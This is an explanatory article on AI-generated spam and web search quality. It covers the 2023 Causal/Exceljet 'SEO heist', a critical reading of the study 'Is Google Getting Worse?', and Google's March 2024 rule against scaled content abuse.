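# Generative AI spam and the quality of web search

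## How mass-produced pages reach search results, and the "SEO heist" of 2023

Search spam means pages or techniques meant to manipulate search rankings rather than help readers. It is nearly as old as web search. In the early 2000s it typically consisted of pages of jumbled keywords that were easy to tell from real articles. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write fluent prose on any subject within seconds, and publishers have used them to put up pages by the thousand. Many people say that web search has become worse as a result. That complaint combines three separate questions: how much AI text is on the web, how much of it searchers see, and whether search results serve people less well than before.

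### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A search engine finds pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and fetches the pages they lead to. Many sites help the crawler by publishing a sitemap, a list of their pages' addresses. The engine analyses the pages and keeps a selection of them in its index. Google's index held about 400 billion documents, out of trillions of pages on the web, according to antitrust trial evidence summarised in Sussman's *Don't Piss Off the SEO Community* (November 2023). When someone types a query, the engine ranks the matching pages in its index. The unpaid results are called organic results.

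To rank pages, a search engine has to judge their quality, but it cannot test billions of pages for truth or usefulness. It relies instead on signals such as the words on the page, how fully the site covers a subject, how many other sites link to it, and what users do after they click. Site owners can imitate most of these, for example by writing a heading that matches a popular query or by covering a subject in two hundred pages instead of five. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of shaping pages and sites so that search engines rank them higher. Legitimate SEO, such as giving a page a clear title, and abusive SEO often target the same signals.

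### What one more page earns, and what it costs

Websites can earn money from visits through advertisers, who pay for views, and through affiliate links, which lead to shops that pay the site a commission when a visitor clicks or buys. Companies that sell their own products hope a few readers will become customers. Even very poor pages can earn money from ads. The Decoder's *AI-powered "SEO Heist"* (2023) described AI-written news sites that published hundreds of articles a day and carried banner ads from Google's own network.

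This income used to be too small to pay a writer for a page on any query that only a few people typed. In *Building 2,000 Unique SEO Pages with GPT-3*, the marketer Mack Grenfell describes how he avoided that cost in 2021 while working for Causal, a startup that sells financial-modelling software. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote a list of financial metrics and a short explanation of each. A template then paired every metric with every accounting or data platform that Causal connected to, producing about 2,000 pages with titles of the form "How to Calculate X in Y". No single page brought more than one user a day, but together they brought several hundred a week. If the total was 500 a week, each page drew about one visitor a month, and a writer paid $20 a page would have cost Causal about $1.50 per visitor over the first year.

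Grenfell took the template, an old idea, from Zapier, which links apps together, and calculated that 100 apps with five possible connections between each pair would yield 29,800 landing pages. GPT-3 wrote the explanatory prose, which had previously needed a person. Prices have kept falling since. In *I built a 60,000 page AI website*, Metehan describes publishing the whole site for $10 as an experiment, but warns that traffic to such pages soon collapses.

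### The Exceljet sitemap

The best-known case came from Grenfell's business partner, Jake Ward. On 24 November 2023, Ward (2023) announced an "SEO heist" on X against a competitor. He named neither the competitor nor the client in the thread, but another marketer worked out within two days that the client was Causal. The fullest account, Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023), followed on 19 December. The competitor was Exceljet, a Microsoft Excel tutorial site that David Bruns founded in 2012.

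Ward described a method that starts with finding a site that already ranks for the desired queries. A publisher converts that site's sitemap into a spreadsheet and feeds the addresses to an AI writing tool, which turns each one into a title and an outline and then into an article. The publisher then posts the articles straight to their own site. The addresses have to be descriptive for this to work. For example, one ending in "how-to-make-soup" might become "A Beginner's Guide to Making Soup". Exceljet's sitemap held roughly 1,800 pages, and Ward claimed to have published 1,800 articles in a few hours.

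Curt del Principe points out in *I Asked Experts if an AI 'SEO Heist' is Worth It* that the tool wrote new text on Exceljet's topics and did not plagiarise the articles themselves. Business Insider's claim that Ward had cloned them is therefore too strong. The sitemap gave Causal a list of subjects that people were known to search for, which Bruns had taken eleven years to build up. On Ward's figures, the average article drew about 2,000 visits in 18 months, or more than 100 a month, though the total may include other Causal pages and a few articles probably took most of the visits. Grenfell's earlier pages, aimed at queries that hardly anyone typed, had averaged about one visit a month.

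The thread made the operation look more recent than it was. Eighteen months before November 2023 was May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Ward used the thread to promote Byword, an AI writing tool, but Grenfell did not announce Byword until October 2022, in *How I grew a site to 10k+ daily visits just using GPT-3* (2022). That post describes the older procedure, in which a script worked through a list of topics and asked GPT-3 for a headline, then a structure, then the text. By then, around six such projects had brought one client more than 10,000 visits a day. Grenfell described the client only as a seller of financial software to businesses, which fits Causal. Other firms did similar work, and *Winning The Google Game*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed 14 that used GPT-3 for search content. Business Insider could not establish when the articles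 modelled on Exceljet first appeared.

Two SEO specialists at the software company HubSpot offered del Principe guesses about why Google's long-standing systems for catching copied text had not stopped these pages. Aja Frost guessed that the wording differed enough from Exceljet's to get past the duplicate filters, and noted that instructions for Excel read much the same whoever writes them. Rory Hope suggested that publishing hundreds of articles at once made the site's coverage look broad. According to Grenfell's post, the client's site already had a fair number of links from other sites, though none to the generated pages, and those pages began to rank within a day or two. They also seem to have benefited from the reputation that the rest of the site had earned.

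### The figures and their unit

Three parties supplied numbers: Ward, Bruns, and Ahrefs, a company that estimates the search traffic of other people's websites.

| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | Visits gained over 18 months | 3.6 million |
| Ward | Visits in October 2023 | 489,509 |
| Ahrefs, in Business Insider | Causal, start of May 2022 | under 10,000 |
| Ahrefs, in Business Insider | Causal, around the start of 2023 | 200,000 |
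| Ahrefs, in Business Insider | Causal, early October 2023 | over 610,000 |
| Ahrefs, in Business Insider | Causal, mid-December 2023 | about 190,000 |
| Bruns, in Business Insider | Exceljet, monthly users in 2022 | about 2 million |
| Bruns, in Business Insider | Exceljet, monthly users by 2023 | just over 1 million |

Business Insider gives the Ahrefs figures as visits per week, but they are almost certainly monthly. Ahrefs' help page *Is Organic Traffic a monthly figure (based on past 30 days)?* confirms that the metric is monthly. Weekly figures would also conflict with Ward's numbers. At 610,000 visits a week, Causal would have had about 2.7 million in October, more than five times what Ward claimed, and Ward had no reason to understate the traffic. Ward put the 18-month total at 3.6 million visits. Straight lines drawn between the Ahrefs points from May 2022 to October 2023 give about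 4.5 million if the figures are monthly and over 19 million if they are weekly. It remains possible that Business Insider saw some other Ahrefs measure.

Even with the right unit, these numbers are rough. For each query where a site ranks, Ahrefs estimates how often people search for it and what share of them will click at that position, then adds up the results. Soulo (2022), in *How Accurate Are the Search Traffic Estimations in Ahrefs?*, compared the company's estimates with Google's data for 1,635 sites and found a median deviation of 49.52%. The gap between 610,000 and 489,509 is much smaller than that deviation.

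### Did Causal take Exceljet's readers?

Ward said Causal had taken Exceljet's traffic, and Bruns came to believe it after a friend passed on the thread. The timing fits loosely, because Exceljet began to slip in late 2022, while Causal was climbing. But if Ward's count is monthly, Causal's traffic was too small to explain the whole decline. Exceljet was down by nearly a million users a month, while Causal's visits came to about half of that in October and averaged about a fifth of it over the 18 months. Even these figures are upper limits on the users Causal could have taken, because one person can make several visits and some visitors will have typed queries for which Exceljet never ranked. The heist could account for the whole decline only if Ward's count is weekly, which would mean 2.7 million visits in a month.

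Exceljet's loss of readers had other possible causes. Before hearing of the thread, Bruns had suspected Google's periodic ranking changes and a technical rebuild of Exceljet that was under way at the time. Business Insider also mentions ordinary competitors. A proper test would check, for each query, which page ranked above Exceljet's and from what date. Neither Ward nor Business Insider offers one. Causal's pages very likely took some of Exceljet's readers, but the published figures don't show that they took most of those it lost.

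Bruns went through Causal's articles and found factual errors in some of them. One article described an Excel feature that does not exist. Bruns told Business Insider that Google had chosen that passage as a featured snippet, the extract it displays in a box above the ordinary results.

Causal knew that some of its pages contained mistakes. Its chief executive, Taimur Abdaal, told Jan-Erik Asplund in *Taimur Abdaal, CEO and co-founder of Causal* that readers occasionally reported one and the company fixed it. He suspected that there were many more, but found it very hard to prioritize looking for them. GPT-3 had cut the cost of writing a page to almost nothing without making it cheaper to check, and checking will rarely look worth the money when each page earns almost nothing.

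### Ward's defence and the replies

Ward was unapologetic, arguing that most large websites already hire cheap writers who know nothing about their subject and reword whatever Google ranks highest. "AI is smarter than 99% of the people writing those articles," Ward wrote. Ward also could not see why doing this should become unethical at scale if it is acceptable to do once.

Andrew Holland, an SEO director with no stake in the affair, agreed in Search Engine Land's *The great SEO heist* that websites had worked this way for years and that Ward had only removed the writers. But the comparison does not fit this case, because Causal's articles were competing with Exceljet's, and Bruns is an expert who tests the formulas before publishing them. Bruns told Business Insider that losing a place to an arguably better article is different from losing it to a machine's article that no human ever reviewed.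 Replying to Ward on LinkedIn, Bruns asked who would answer for material "not reviewed or tested by anyone who cares".

Scale is also more harmful than Ward made out. A page of search results has only a few places near the top, and Ward claimed first-page positions for 13,000 queries, each of which pushed somebody else down. When every reworded article meant paying a writer, the expense limited how many appeared, which could make the practice tolerable. Ben Werdmuller (2023), in *We pulled off an SEO heist that stole 3.6M total traffic*, feared that hundreds or thousands of marketers would read the thread and think of doing the same.

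PC Gamer's *Wannabe supervillain pulls AI 'heist' to steal competitor traffic* likened the episode to the old trick of selling people a secret for getting rich. The comparison has some merit, because the thread ended with an invitation to sign up for Byword and get five free articles, which gave Ward a commercial interest in large traffic numbers. Abdaal told Asplund that the traffic was not of high quality and brought few of the sales leads that Causal, the client, wanted. Abdaal also called AI-driven SEO "slimy and dishonorable" and said that Causal would not run the experiment again.

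### The fall, and what came after

Causal's pages had ranked for a year and a half, but they vanished within days of the thread. According to Sussman's roundup, on 29 November the marketer Ross Hudgens could find no rankings for the site and only its home page in Google's index. Ahrefs' traffic estimate fell more slowly, to about 190,000 visits by mid-December, down 69% from early October. The slower decline may be an artefact, because Ahrefs rechecks positions for less popular queries as rarely as once every two months and can keep counting visits to pages that have already disappeared.

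Many in the SEO industry assumed a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer at Google imposes on a site. Search Engine Land states this as fact, but says a few lines later that Google's algorithms might have detected the scheme on their own. Google never confirmed a penalty and declined to comment on specific websites. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Kutz, told Business Insider only that AI can help people make good content and can also be misused. Google's rule at the time, which it rewrote in March 2024, allowed AI text unless its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Patrick Stox, an SEO expert at Ahrefs, could not confirm a penalty either, but thought almost nothing else would cause such a drop unless Causal had deleted a large number of pages. That exception deserves more weight than it got, because Ward told Business Insider that the client wanted no more exposure, and Causal might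 well have taken the pages down itself. Google had also just completed a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems, on 28 November, but core updates reorder results and do not normally remove a whole site from the index.

Causal joined the Lucanet Group, a maker of finance software, on 31 October 2024. As of December 2026, Bruns still runs Exceljet, which sells video training alongside its free articles and advertises its content as "100% human".

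Causal's steep rise and sudden fall turned out to be common. In May 2026 the search consultant Lily Ray, in *It Works Until It Doesn't*, reported on more than 220 websites that had used AI content tools, most of which she found through success stories that the tools' vendors publish. By Ahrefs estimates, 54% of them had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, and 22% had lost at least 75%. Typically the number of pages grew fast for six to twelve months, traffic peaked three to six months after the page count did, and most of the gain was gone within another year. Ray claims only a correlation, and there is reason to discount even that a little, because vendors pick their success stories when traffic is high and any site measured from its peak will show a loss. Search traffic was also falling more generally. Page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December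 2025 across the publishers that the analytics firm Chartbeat tracks, according to Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers as Google search traffic drops 60%*. A site with no AI text could therefore also lose 30% from its peak, but the general decline is less likely to explain losses of 75%.

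## What the study "Is Google Getting Worse?" measured

Two months before Ward's thread, four computer scientists in Germany finished collecting a year of search results to test a complaint that had rested on anecdotes. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) examined searches for product reviews, where a high ranking earns publishers money through affiliate links whether or not they have tested anything. Matti Wiegmann had noticed the problem while shopping for a messenger bag, according to *Is Google search getting worse?* (2024), an episode of NPR's The Indicator from Planet Money.

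### Queries, engines and the baseline

The researchers took product categories from two public lists, one of them Google's, and put the word "best" in front of each. They dropped near-duplicates and categories that people don't review in the usual way, such as live animals and airplanes. That left 7,392 queries, some common ("best headphones") and some rare ("best anvils"). For each query, they saved the top 20 organic results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage. They used Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google, as a substitute for Google itself. They first collected results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to 19 September 2023. Each round produced about 148,000 results per engine.

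The study effectively compared two search engines rather than three, because DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's. Startpage is also an imperfect substitute for Google. In the Privacy Guides forum thread *Startpage update (no longer uses Google results)*, users quote a support page according to which Startpage sends queries to both Google and Bing. But Startpage's results in the study differed clearly from Bing's and shifted after Google's updates, so they probably came mostly from Google at the time.

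For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine, using the 200 million most popular pages in ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of web pages. ChatNoir ranks pages with the BM25 formula, which scores a page by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. The formula does not use links, clicks or reputation, and few publishers, if any, design their pages to rank well on ChatNoir.

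A program then counted the words, headings and images on each page. It also compared every link with the address patterns of the nine largest affiliate networks, so it missed links to smaller networks. It marked a page as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "our favorite" or "top picks". This crude rule was right for 79% of the 200 pages the group checked by hand. Finally, two of the researchers sorted the most frequent sites into seven classes. Their spam class covers only product lists that look machine-made and have no genuine editorial content. Where the two disagreed, they gave the site the benefit of the doubt.

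### Affiliate pages and spam sites

The first three rows below come from the paper. The last divides the first row by the second.

| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir | ClueWeb22 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages marked as reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 9% (4 of 45) | 23% (14 of 62) | 31% (19 of 62) | 3% (1 of 30) | not measured |
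| Affiliate pages per 100 reviews | 54 | 71 | 69 | 46 | 34 |

People who search for the best headphones are asking for reviews, and reviews carry affiliate links, so some of the affiliate pages in the results are to be expected. Comparison with ChatNoir gives a rough estimate of how many. Matching the words of the queries raised the share of affiliate pages from 2.35% to 18%, nearly eightfold, and Google's ranking raised it by a further factor of 1.6. Most of that further rise can also be explained by reviews, because Google returned more of them than ChatNoir did. Per 100 reviews, Startpage showed 54 affiliate pages and ChatNoir 46. Bing's higher share of affiliate pages is harder to explain this way.

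The abstract makes a stronger claim, that most search results use affiliate marketing. The study's own figures of 29% to 42% contradict this. In the introduction, the researchers make the claim only about high-ranking product reviews, for which it could be true. Even so, if every affiliate page on Startpage were a review, just 54% of its reviews would have affiliate links. The first press report, 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, quoted the abstract's version.

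The spam percentages count sites, not results, so they do not measure how often searchers encountered spam sites. On Startpage, 9% means four of 45 sites, and reclassifying one site would change the figure by about two percentage points. Magazines were much more common, at 14 of the 45 sites, and many run a separate section of product reviews to earn commissions. Wiegmann's complaint on The Indicator from Planet Money was largely about these sections, which rank well but give shoppers little useful information.

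### A correlation of −0.99

"Is Google Getting Worse?" found a correlation of −0.99 between a page's position and its number of affiliate links across the results from Startpage and Bing. A correlation of −1 would put every point exactly on a downward-sloping straight line, so the figure makes it sound as if affiliate links almost entirely determine where a page ranks.

The points are averages, however. For each position from 1 to 20, the group left out pages with more than 40 affiliate links and computed the mean number of affiliate links on the rest. Each mean covers so many pages that the differences between individual pages cancel out, and even points with a gentle slope fall almost perfectly on a line.

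On Google, the slope was about −0.20, meaning that pages had on average a fifth of an affiliate link fewer with each step down the list, or about four fewer at position 20 than at position 1. Individual pages differ by far more than that, since 71% of Startpage's results had no affiliate links and others had dozens. For individual pages, the correlation is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the positions (5.8 for positions 1 to 20) and divided by the standard deviation of the link counts, which the paper does not give. If that were 8, which is plausible with so many zeros, the correlation would be about −0.14, and the number of affiliate links on a page would be almost useless for predicting its rank. Bevendorff and colleagues say that affiliate links alone cannot predict rank. When they tried to predict rank from links, the correlation weakened to −0.62, even with the pages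 grouped into bins.

Reviews were more common near the top, as they should be for these queries, and longer pages also ranked higher. Both tend to carry more affiliate links, so finding more of these links near the top does not show that Google rewards them.

In the last two collections, from the end of August 2023, the slope on Google flattened to −0.07, a difference of only 1.3 links between the top and bottom of the list. The correlation changed little, to −0.92, because it measures how closely the averages fit a line, not how far apart they are. The researchers took the flattening as a sign that Google had begun to rank some affiliate pages lower, but they could not tell whether it would last.

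### What changed over the year

The researchers had considered in advance whether spam would grow, shrink, or come and go as search engines and spammers took turns adjusting. They judged the last most likely, though they also saw some improvement on every engine.

Most spam sites on Google were short-lived and vanished soon after an update. Two of the larger ones, findthisbest.com and bestreviews.guide, lasted through many rounds of data collection, though they often dropped out of the results for a while after an update. A typical spam site began as a plausible review site and then switched to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon's search results. Some had probably been sold or hijacked before the switch. Between updates, affiliate pages in general slowly regained ground.

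To follow the most heavily monetised pages, the researchers tracked the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page, the number that only one page in twenty exceeds. On Google, this number dropped sharply after September 2022 and again, by less, after updates in February and April 2023. The large drop is measured from a single collection in August 2022, just before two updates that the researchers credit with the strongest effect of the period. If they had started with the next collection, in October, Google's improvement would have looked much smaller.

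Bing's percentile rose until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70% between February and August, though it was still high at the end. Microsoft publishes less about its ranking changes than Google does, so the researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam. Some of the spam sites may instead have shut down after Google stopped sending them visitors.

### Repetitive vocabulary, and the question of AI

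*Is Google Getting Worse?* reports that the type-token ratio declined steadily over the year, the only trend that pointed towards a decline in quality on all the engines. The ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. In a talk on earlier work, *The Impact of Online Affiliate Marketing on Web Search* (2022), Bevendorff and colleagues had called the ratio their strongest measure of quality because it fell as pages carried more affiliate links. In the later paper, they conclude that text quality may not have improved even where spam had receded.

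The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, whoever writes it. If the first hundred words of an article contain 70 different words and the next hundred add 45 new ones, the ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.58 even though the writing is no worse. The higher-ranked pages were longer, so length alone could explain their lower ratio.

The group also measured the share of function words such as "the" and "of", which does not automatically fall as a text gets longer. The share was higher on better-ranked pages, and the group took this as further evidence of repetitive text. In the 2022 talk, however, they had taken a lower share as a sign of synthetic text, so it is unclear whether a high or a low share is supposed to indicate poor quality.

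The evidence for a decline over time is weaker still. The paper describes a fall in the average ratio, but its graph plots the 95th percentile, with values around 0.9. The average page had a ratio of about 0.42, and normally only a very short text reaches 0.9. The falling line might mean the engines were returning fewer nearly empty pages, which would be an improvement. A fairer test would compare equal lengths of text, such as the first 300 words of every page.

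The group also described the wording of high-ranking pages as "potentially AI-generated", and predicted that generative AI would make harmless content and spam even harder to tell apart. They ran no AI-text detector, so the description is conjecture. Templates and hurried writers also produce repetitive prose. The collections were well timed for a test, since they began on a regular basis about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A test may still be possible, because the group archived the linked pages and offers its crawls to researchers on request as the *Webis Product SERP Corpus 2024* (2024).

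### The headlines and Google's reply

Press coverage in January 2024 treated the question in the paper's title as answered. 404 Media's headline said that Google "really has gotten worse", and Mashable's, preserved in a repost as National News Broadcast's *It's not just you, Google Search really has gotten worse* (2024), was nearly the same. Gizmodo's headline, *You're Not Imagining It*, also implied a decline, although the article acknowledged further down that Google's results had improved during the study. *Is Google search getting worse?*, a notice from OpenWebSearch.eu, the European project that funded the work, gave the answer "New research says yes".

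Barry Schwartz, who has long covered search engines, objected on Search Engine Roundtable that Mashable's headline did not match the paper. The researchers had concluded that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" in the amount of affiliate spam. In a longer article for Search Engine Land, *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, Schwartz compared the situation to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

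Schwartz was right about affiliate spam, which is also what the group measured best. The headlines had some basis in the paper, where the group writes that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game" and reports a decline in text quality. But the evidence for that decline is the doubtful type-token ratio, and the other negative findings describe how much spam there was, not whether it was growing. A reader could fairly conclude that Google's product results were poor in 2023, but the data do not support the claim that they had been better before.

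Google's Search Liaison account, which speaks for the company on search, agreed in a reply to Schwartz that the study had found better results "despite headlines out there saying the opposite". Google counted two spam sites among the most common domains at the start of the study and one at the end, a change too small to prove much. It also pointed out that the data stop in September 2023. The data therefore don't cover a reviews update that November or the much larger changes of March 2024.

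A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the billions of other queries Google handles daily. The spokesperson also said that Google had done better than its rivals and that "numerous third parties" had found the same for other kinds of query, but named none. Google could do better than Bing and still have got worse, so this comparison does not answer the complaint. In June 2024 Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, told The Indicator from Planet Money that search was not getting worse.

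Some press complaints were about things the group had not measured. Confino (2024), in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, quoted Lily Ray, the search consultant who later studied sites with AI content tools. Ray blamed changes that Google made between May and November 2023 to favour forums and other user-written pages, where spammers then planted their links. The group stopped collecting data before those changes were complete, so Ray could be right about the winter of 2023 without contradicting the paper.

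### Other queries, earlier years and human judges

Google's point about the narrow choice of queries is fair, and Bevendorff and colleagues themselves call product reviews particularly vulnerable. Studying reviews is a sensible way to look for spam but a poor basis for judging search as a whole. In *Product Spam on YouTube* (2024), they found that at least a third of the review videos they retrieved were spam or of low quality, so part of the problem seems to lie with product reviews rather than with web search. Outside that genre, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports repeated crawls of Google for roughly 1.4 million queries. The average quality of the sites improved slightly, and three core updates and two spam updates made little difference to it.

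The lack of earlier data is more serious. People who say Google has got worse usually mean over several years, and nobody can go back and collect the results of 2015 or 2019. The 2022 talk offers a partial substitute, since the group had counted longer English pages with Amazon affiliate links in large crawls of the web. There were 3.2 million among 2.6 billion pages in 2020 and 3.5 million among 2.9 billion in 2022. Their share of the crawled pages stayed at about 0.12%, though they could still have been climbing in the rankings.

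The group also never asked anyone whether a page had helped them choose a product. They took their page measures largely from Google's advice to site owners, but a page with 15 affiliate links and plain vocabulary may be exactly what a buyer needs, and a well-written one may recommend bad headphones. Human ratings would settle this but are expensive. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that academic studies with human judges typically covered fewer than 100 queries, and that researchers still lack a robust, affordable way to track search quality over time.

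The same group could most easily extend the series, but apparently has not. dblp's list of Janek Bevendorff's publications, last updated in December 2025, contains no repeat of the study. His work that year was mostly on detecting AI-written text, along with tools for search experiments. In November 2026, *GEOHunter*, a study of a network that places promotional articles for AI systems to cite, still used the 2024 figures for comparison on product searches.

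## Google's March 2024 update and its rule against scaled content abuse

The largest change that the German study did not cover came on 5 March 2024, when Google launched a core update, a spam update and three new spam policies. These could affect how much AI text searchers saw, but could not stop anyone from putting it on the web.

### Three launches on one day

The core update changed several ranking systems together. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), it aimed to show fewer pages that seem made to attract clicks. In its main announcement, *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google gave the example of sites "created primarily to match very specific search queries". Grenfell's 2,000 template pages for Causal fit that description well. The rollout lasted until 19 April.

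The spam update improved the automated systems that look for breaches of Google's spam policies, and the new policies changed what counts as a breach. A site can fall in the rankings after a core update without having broken any rule, because Google now prefers other pages. Google does not notify owners when a core update or an automated spam demotion lowers their site's ranking, so those who lost visitors that spring often could not tell which change was responsible.

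The first new policy forbids expired domain abuse, which means buying a lapsed web address and filling it with low-value pages that profit from the old site's reputation, such as casino content on a former elementary school's address. The second, on site reputation abuse, took effect on 5 May 2024. It covers pages from outside companies that an established site hosts mainly to help those pages rank better, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site. Google now applies this policy differently in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where it takes no manual action against such pages but may rank them separately from the host site. The third policy, on scaled content abuse, is the most relevant to AI text.

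### From a ban on automation to a test of purpose

Google's guidelines had long forbidden "automatically generated content", according to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026) by Luis Rijo, who runs the marketing news site PPC Land. In April 2022, Google narrowed the ban to content intended to manipulate rankings, which left room for useful machine-written pages. That same month, however, Google's John Mueller told site owners that the output of machine learning was "still automatically generated content" and therefore against the guidelines. He made no exception for useful pages. Causal's traffic began to climb in May 2022.

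In February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Google told publishers that it allowed appropriate use of AI (Google, 2023). It pointed out that automation had long produced useful sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts. It also said that it had responded to an earlier wave of mass-produced articles by human writers by improving its ranking systems rather than banning human writing. The guidance reversed Mueller's answer, but the written rule against using automation mainly to manipulate rankings stayed in place.

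Under the 2024 rule, it no longer matters whether a page was produced by automation. Google said it could no longer always tell whether machines alone had produced a page, since a person may have edited a model's draft or a model may have reworded a person's. A publisher could also avoid the old rule by hiring freelancers to write the same worthless pages by hand. Google described the new policy as in the same spirit as the old one, and its purpose is the same, but it covers more publishers.

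Part of Ward's defence of the "SEO heist" was that AI had only taken over the work of cheap human writers. That is no excuse under Google's rule, which forbids scaled content from either source when its main purpose is to manipulate rankings.

### The wording and its five examples

The definition has stayed the same since 2024. A publisher commits scaled content abuse by producing pages in large numbers with the "primary purpose of manipulating search rankings", rather than to help users. Google adds that the practice typically involves large amounts of unoriginal content of little or no value, "no matter how it's created", and gives five examples:

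- using generative AI or similar tools to make many pages that add no value for users;
- scraping feeds, search results or other content to make many pages of little value, including by automatic translation or the swapping of synonyms;
- stitching together content from different web pages without adding value;
- creating several sites to hide how much content there is;
- creating many pages that make little or no sense to a reader but contain search keywords.

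Only the first example mentions generative AI, and the last describes the keyword pages of the early 2000s. Whether a site breaks the rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google cannot observe directly. Google has to infer it largely from the pages, so most of the examples describe pages without value.

### Two invented sites

Suppose a chain of bicycle workshops uses a language model to turn the records of all its repairs into 2,000 pages, one for each model of bicycle, showing which parts fail most often and what it costs to replace them. Nobody else has these figures, so each page offers cyclists something new. The site should comply with Google's rule, even if the language model wrote all the text and even if the chain hoped for a high ranking.

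The case becomes harder if the chain has plenty of records for 300 bicycles but only one or two repairs for each of the other 1,700. The language model fills the pages for those 1,700 with general advice about brakes and chains that any cycling site could offer, so 85% of the pages add almost nothing and look like Google's first example. Someone must decide whether a site with 300 good pages and 1,700 poor ones exists to help cyclists or to attract search traffic. Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count, publishing rate or ratio at which the rule applies.

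A second invented site takes every recipe on a rival's website and has a language model reword it. This matches the second example and also falls under Google's separate policy on scraping, which covers copied pages that a publisher has changed only slightly. The scraping policy does not require a large number of pages, so rewording just twenty could breach it.

If the site takes only the rival's list of dishes and has the model write new recipes, as Causal did with Exceljet's topics, the copying examples no longer apply. Whether the site breaks the rule then depends on whether the new pages add anything. They probably add enough if a cook tests every recipe and corrects the quantities, but probably not if the publisher posts them unread. The two versions could look almost identical, with the same headings and fluent prose, so Google's systems would have to distinguish them by indirect signs,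 such as whether readers come back or other cooks link to the page.

### How Google enforces the rule

Most enforcement is automatic. Google's machine-learning system, SpamBrain, looks for patterns typical of spam, however the spam was produced, and Google improves the system through spam updates. When SpamBrain detects spam on a site, the site's pages rank lower or disappear from the results, and Google does not notify the owner.

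Human reviewers at Google can also impose a manual action. The site's owner then receives a notice in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, and can ask Google to reconsider after fixing the problem. Google tells sites that host scaled content to exclude it from search, which they can do by deleting the pages or adding a tag that keeps them out of the index.

A site that breaks the rule can also lose advertising income. Rijo points out that Google's rules for publishers forbid Google's ads on pages that violate its search spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to pages it has removed from search through a manual action. If Google enforces the publisher rule consistently, it should hurt sites that earn most of their income from Google's banner ads.

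Search Engine Roundtable reported a wave of manual actions within days of the March 2024 announcement. Google's two announcements do not give the number of sites it removed, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the spring's upheaval came from human reviewers.

Google's quality raters, whom people often confuse with these reviewers, score samples of search results according to published guidelines. The guidelines require the lowest score for a site built from valueless mass-produced content, even when raters cannot tell how the publisher made the content. Using AI is not enough for a low score. The passages reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* state that people can use AI tools for both high-quality and low-quality work.

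Google uses raters' scores to test its ranking systems, not to change the rank of individual pages. If raters give the lowest score to many results for medical queries, for instance, Google learns that its systems are showing bad medical pages, but those pages keep their rank until Google changes the systems or a reviewer acts against them.

### What "45% less" could mean

In March 2024, Google forecast that its changes would reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content in search results" by 40%. On 26 April, a week after the rollout ended, it updated the announcement to say that searchers would now see 45% less of this content. This is Google's most specific claim about the effect of the changes, and it is very hard to interpret.

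The 45% figure covers both the March update and earlier work on the ranking systems, which began in 2022. Google did not say how much of the reduction came from each. If the earlier work had removed 30 of every 100 bad results, the March update cut the remaining 70 to 55, a reduction of 21%. If the earlier work had removed only 10, the update cut the remaining 90 to 55, a reduction of 39%.

Google also didn't say how common bad results were before the 45% cut. If they made up 20 of every 100 results, the cut would leave 11, and a searcher who looks at ten results would see about one bad one instead of two. If they made up only 2 of every 100, it would leave 1.1, and most searchers would never notice. Google said its aim since 2022 had been to keep such content "at very low levels". If it was anywhere near that aim, the second case is closer to the truth, and the improvement was small in absolute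 terms.

Google did not define "low-quality, unoriginal content" or describe the sample of searches it used. It also did not say in its announcement whether the measurement accounted for a page's position in the results, although a bad page in first place reaches many more people than one in twentieth. "Low-quality, unoriginal content" also includes bad pages by human writers, so the figure does not measure how much AI text searchers were seeing.

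It is also unclear what baseline Google used. It may have compared the results of April 2024 with those of 2022, or with what its old systems would have shown on the same day. The two methods can give opposite impressions when the supply of spam is growing. Suppose that 4 results in 100 were bad in 2022, and that by 2024 the old systems would have let through 8. A 45% cut from 8 leaves 4.4, so Google could truthfully report a large reduction even though searchers were seeing slightly more bad results than in 2022.

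Many people in the SEO trade did not believe Google's forecast. When Barry Schwartz polled his followers on X, about 80% of 1,385 voters expected the updates not to reduce low-quality results (*~80% Feel Google's March Core & Spam Updates Won't Reduce Low-Quality Search Results*, Search Engine Roundtable, 2024). The voters were self-selected, many probably earned their living from rankings, and they voted before the changes had taken effect, so the poll is evidence of distrust in Google but not of how the updates affected results.

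Google has some points in its favour. It handles billions of queries a day, whereas the German study used 7,392, all about products. It also has raters, whom most academics could not afford. Publishing its test queries and scoring method would help spammers tune their pages to pass. The German study also found less affiliate spam on Google during the year to September 2023, which falls within the period of Google's claim. This finding agrees with the direction of the claim, though not necessarily its size.

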